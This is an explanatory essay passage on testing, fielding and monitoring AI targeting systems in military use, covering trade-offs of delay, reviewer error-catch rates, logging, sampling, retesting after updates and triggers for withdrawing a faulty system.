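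Whether to delay fielding a system for more testing depends on how likely a serious fault is. Suppose a new air-defence system would save two lives a month but might have a hidden fault that would kill 30 people. Three months of testing would find the fault half the time, but the system would have saved six lives in those months. If the chance of a fault is 10%, testing saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5 lives on average, so the force should field the system now. At 50%, testing saves 7.5 lives, so the force should wait. In peacetime a delay leads to few deaths, so testing is nearly always worthwhile. Nobody knows the chance of a fault in advance, but recognition models have often done so badly in new scenes that 10% seems optimistic for a system untested in its intended conditions.

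A force that fields faulty software everywhere can repeat one mistake in many places before anyone has diagnosed it. This is a better reason for caution than the common argument that harm from an untested weapon can't be undone, because deaths caused by delay can't be undone either. Fielding in stages reduces the risk of repeated mistakes and still gives some units the system early.

Skipping tests may not speed up adoption. War on the Rocks argues that operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then work around it. The same article warns that fluent, precise recommendations may make operators defer too much. Both can happen, but they need different remedies. The West Point experiment supports the point about trust, but merely describing the source as well tested was enough to gain trust there, so an army could also win its operators' trust with a poor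 test. A better aim than trust alone is to help operators understand a system's strengths and limitations, which Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times good testing should do.

Anthropic considers frontier models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and tried to keep the right to limit such uses of Claude. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and the June memorandum ordered the government to end contracts with companies that restrict what the Pentagon can do with their technology. War on the Rocks has reservations about letting companies make such policy decisions, but it objects that the Pentagon now has an incentive to prefer suppliers with fewer limits while lacking the means to check what any supplier delivers.

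Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks Anthropic drew its line in the wrong place. Often the only difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system is a person prone to automation bias. She argues that if the models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support.

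Khlaaf's conclusion follows if the person catches almost nothing. In the invented exercise, the team caught 76% of the planted errors at 1,000 targets a day and 30% at 5,000. If 10% of a model's recommendations were wrong, review at those rates would cut the error rate to 2.4% at the slower pace but only to 7% at the faster one. So a model can be too unreliable to fire a weapon and still be acceptable as an adviser, if its reviewers have time and separate evidence. Khlaaf is right that having a reviewer proves nothing, and anyone who relies on Anthropic's distinction should have to show what share of errors the reviewers catch.

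Her claim that generative AI is often only about 50% accurate is harder to use, because accuracy depends so much on the task. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark, HalluLens, on which models gave made-up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. It also tests unaided recall, whereas a targeting assistant usually works from documents and images it is given. A buyer needs error rates for the actual task, which would have to come from tests like those in the earlier sections.

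### Monitoring after fielding

An unchanged model can still perform worse over time, because the enemy, the season and the theatre change. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists continuous monitoring as one of four phases in an AI system's life, alongside design, development and deployment.

Monitoring starts with a log, which should record the sensor data, the conditions, the model version, the stated confidence and the operator's next action for each answer. Testers can then compare the logged inputs with the conditions they tested. If fog made up 5% of the test missions and makes up 30% of this month's, the average result from testing no longer applies, and testers can see this before anyone has confirmed an error. Drones that crash or lose their link leave gaps in the log, so testers should report how many records are missing. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon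 often can't use data from its own operations to train AI because its contracts with vendors don't secure the rights. Before signing, a buyer should make sure the contract grants rights to the logs and to their use in testing.

A separate team should check a random sample of outcomes each month, because inputs alone don't show whether the system's answers were right. The sample should include objects that the system ignored and recommendations that operators rejected, since a review of strikes alone will never find a missed launcher. The team should separately count the cases where nobody can establish the truth, because leaving them out could make the error rate look lower than it is.

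Suppose the error rate in testing was 2% and the team checks 300 answers a month, so it expects about 6 errors. If the team has agreed to act on 12 or more, chance alone will trigger action in about one month in 50. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the count will reach 12 in the first month about four times out of five. A sample of 50 answers would be nearly useless here, because the expected number of errors would rise only from 1 to 2.5.

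Testers have to repeat their tests after each model update, even when the new version is more accurate on average. If an update corrects 50 answers out of 1,000 and spoils 30 that used to be right, accuracy rises by two points. But if most of the 30 are ambulances that the model now labels as military lorries, the unit should keep the old version. Testers need a set of images that the vendor has never seen, and they should add recent footage to keep it current. The contract should forbid the vendor from changing the model without notice. A new confidence threshold, database or screen layout can change the results as much as a new model, so testers should retest after those changes too.

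If several automated systems work near one another, the logs should also record which actions triggered others. A rise in such reactions is a warning even when nobody has been hurt, and testers can use the records to replace the guesses in their joint simulations.

Before fielding the system, when they have no operation to protect, commanders should agree on the triggers for restricting or withdrawing it. A trigger might be 12 errors in the monthly sample, one attack on a medical vehicle, or a week without logs. Each trigger needs a set response and an officer with the authority to order it. The response might be to ban use in fog, require a person to approve every engagement, or switch the system off. Units should also practise working without the system and keep enough trained analysts to do so. If 20 people with Maven now do what once took more than 2,000, switching it off in the middle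 of a campaign would remove most of a unit's capacity to find targets, so its commander will be tempted to keep a faulty system running.
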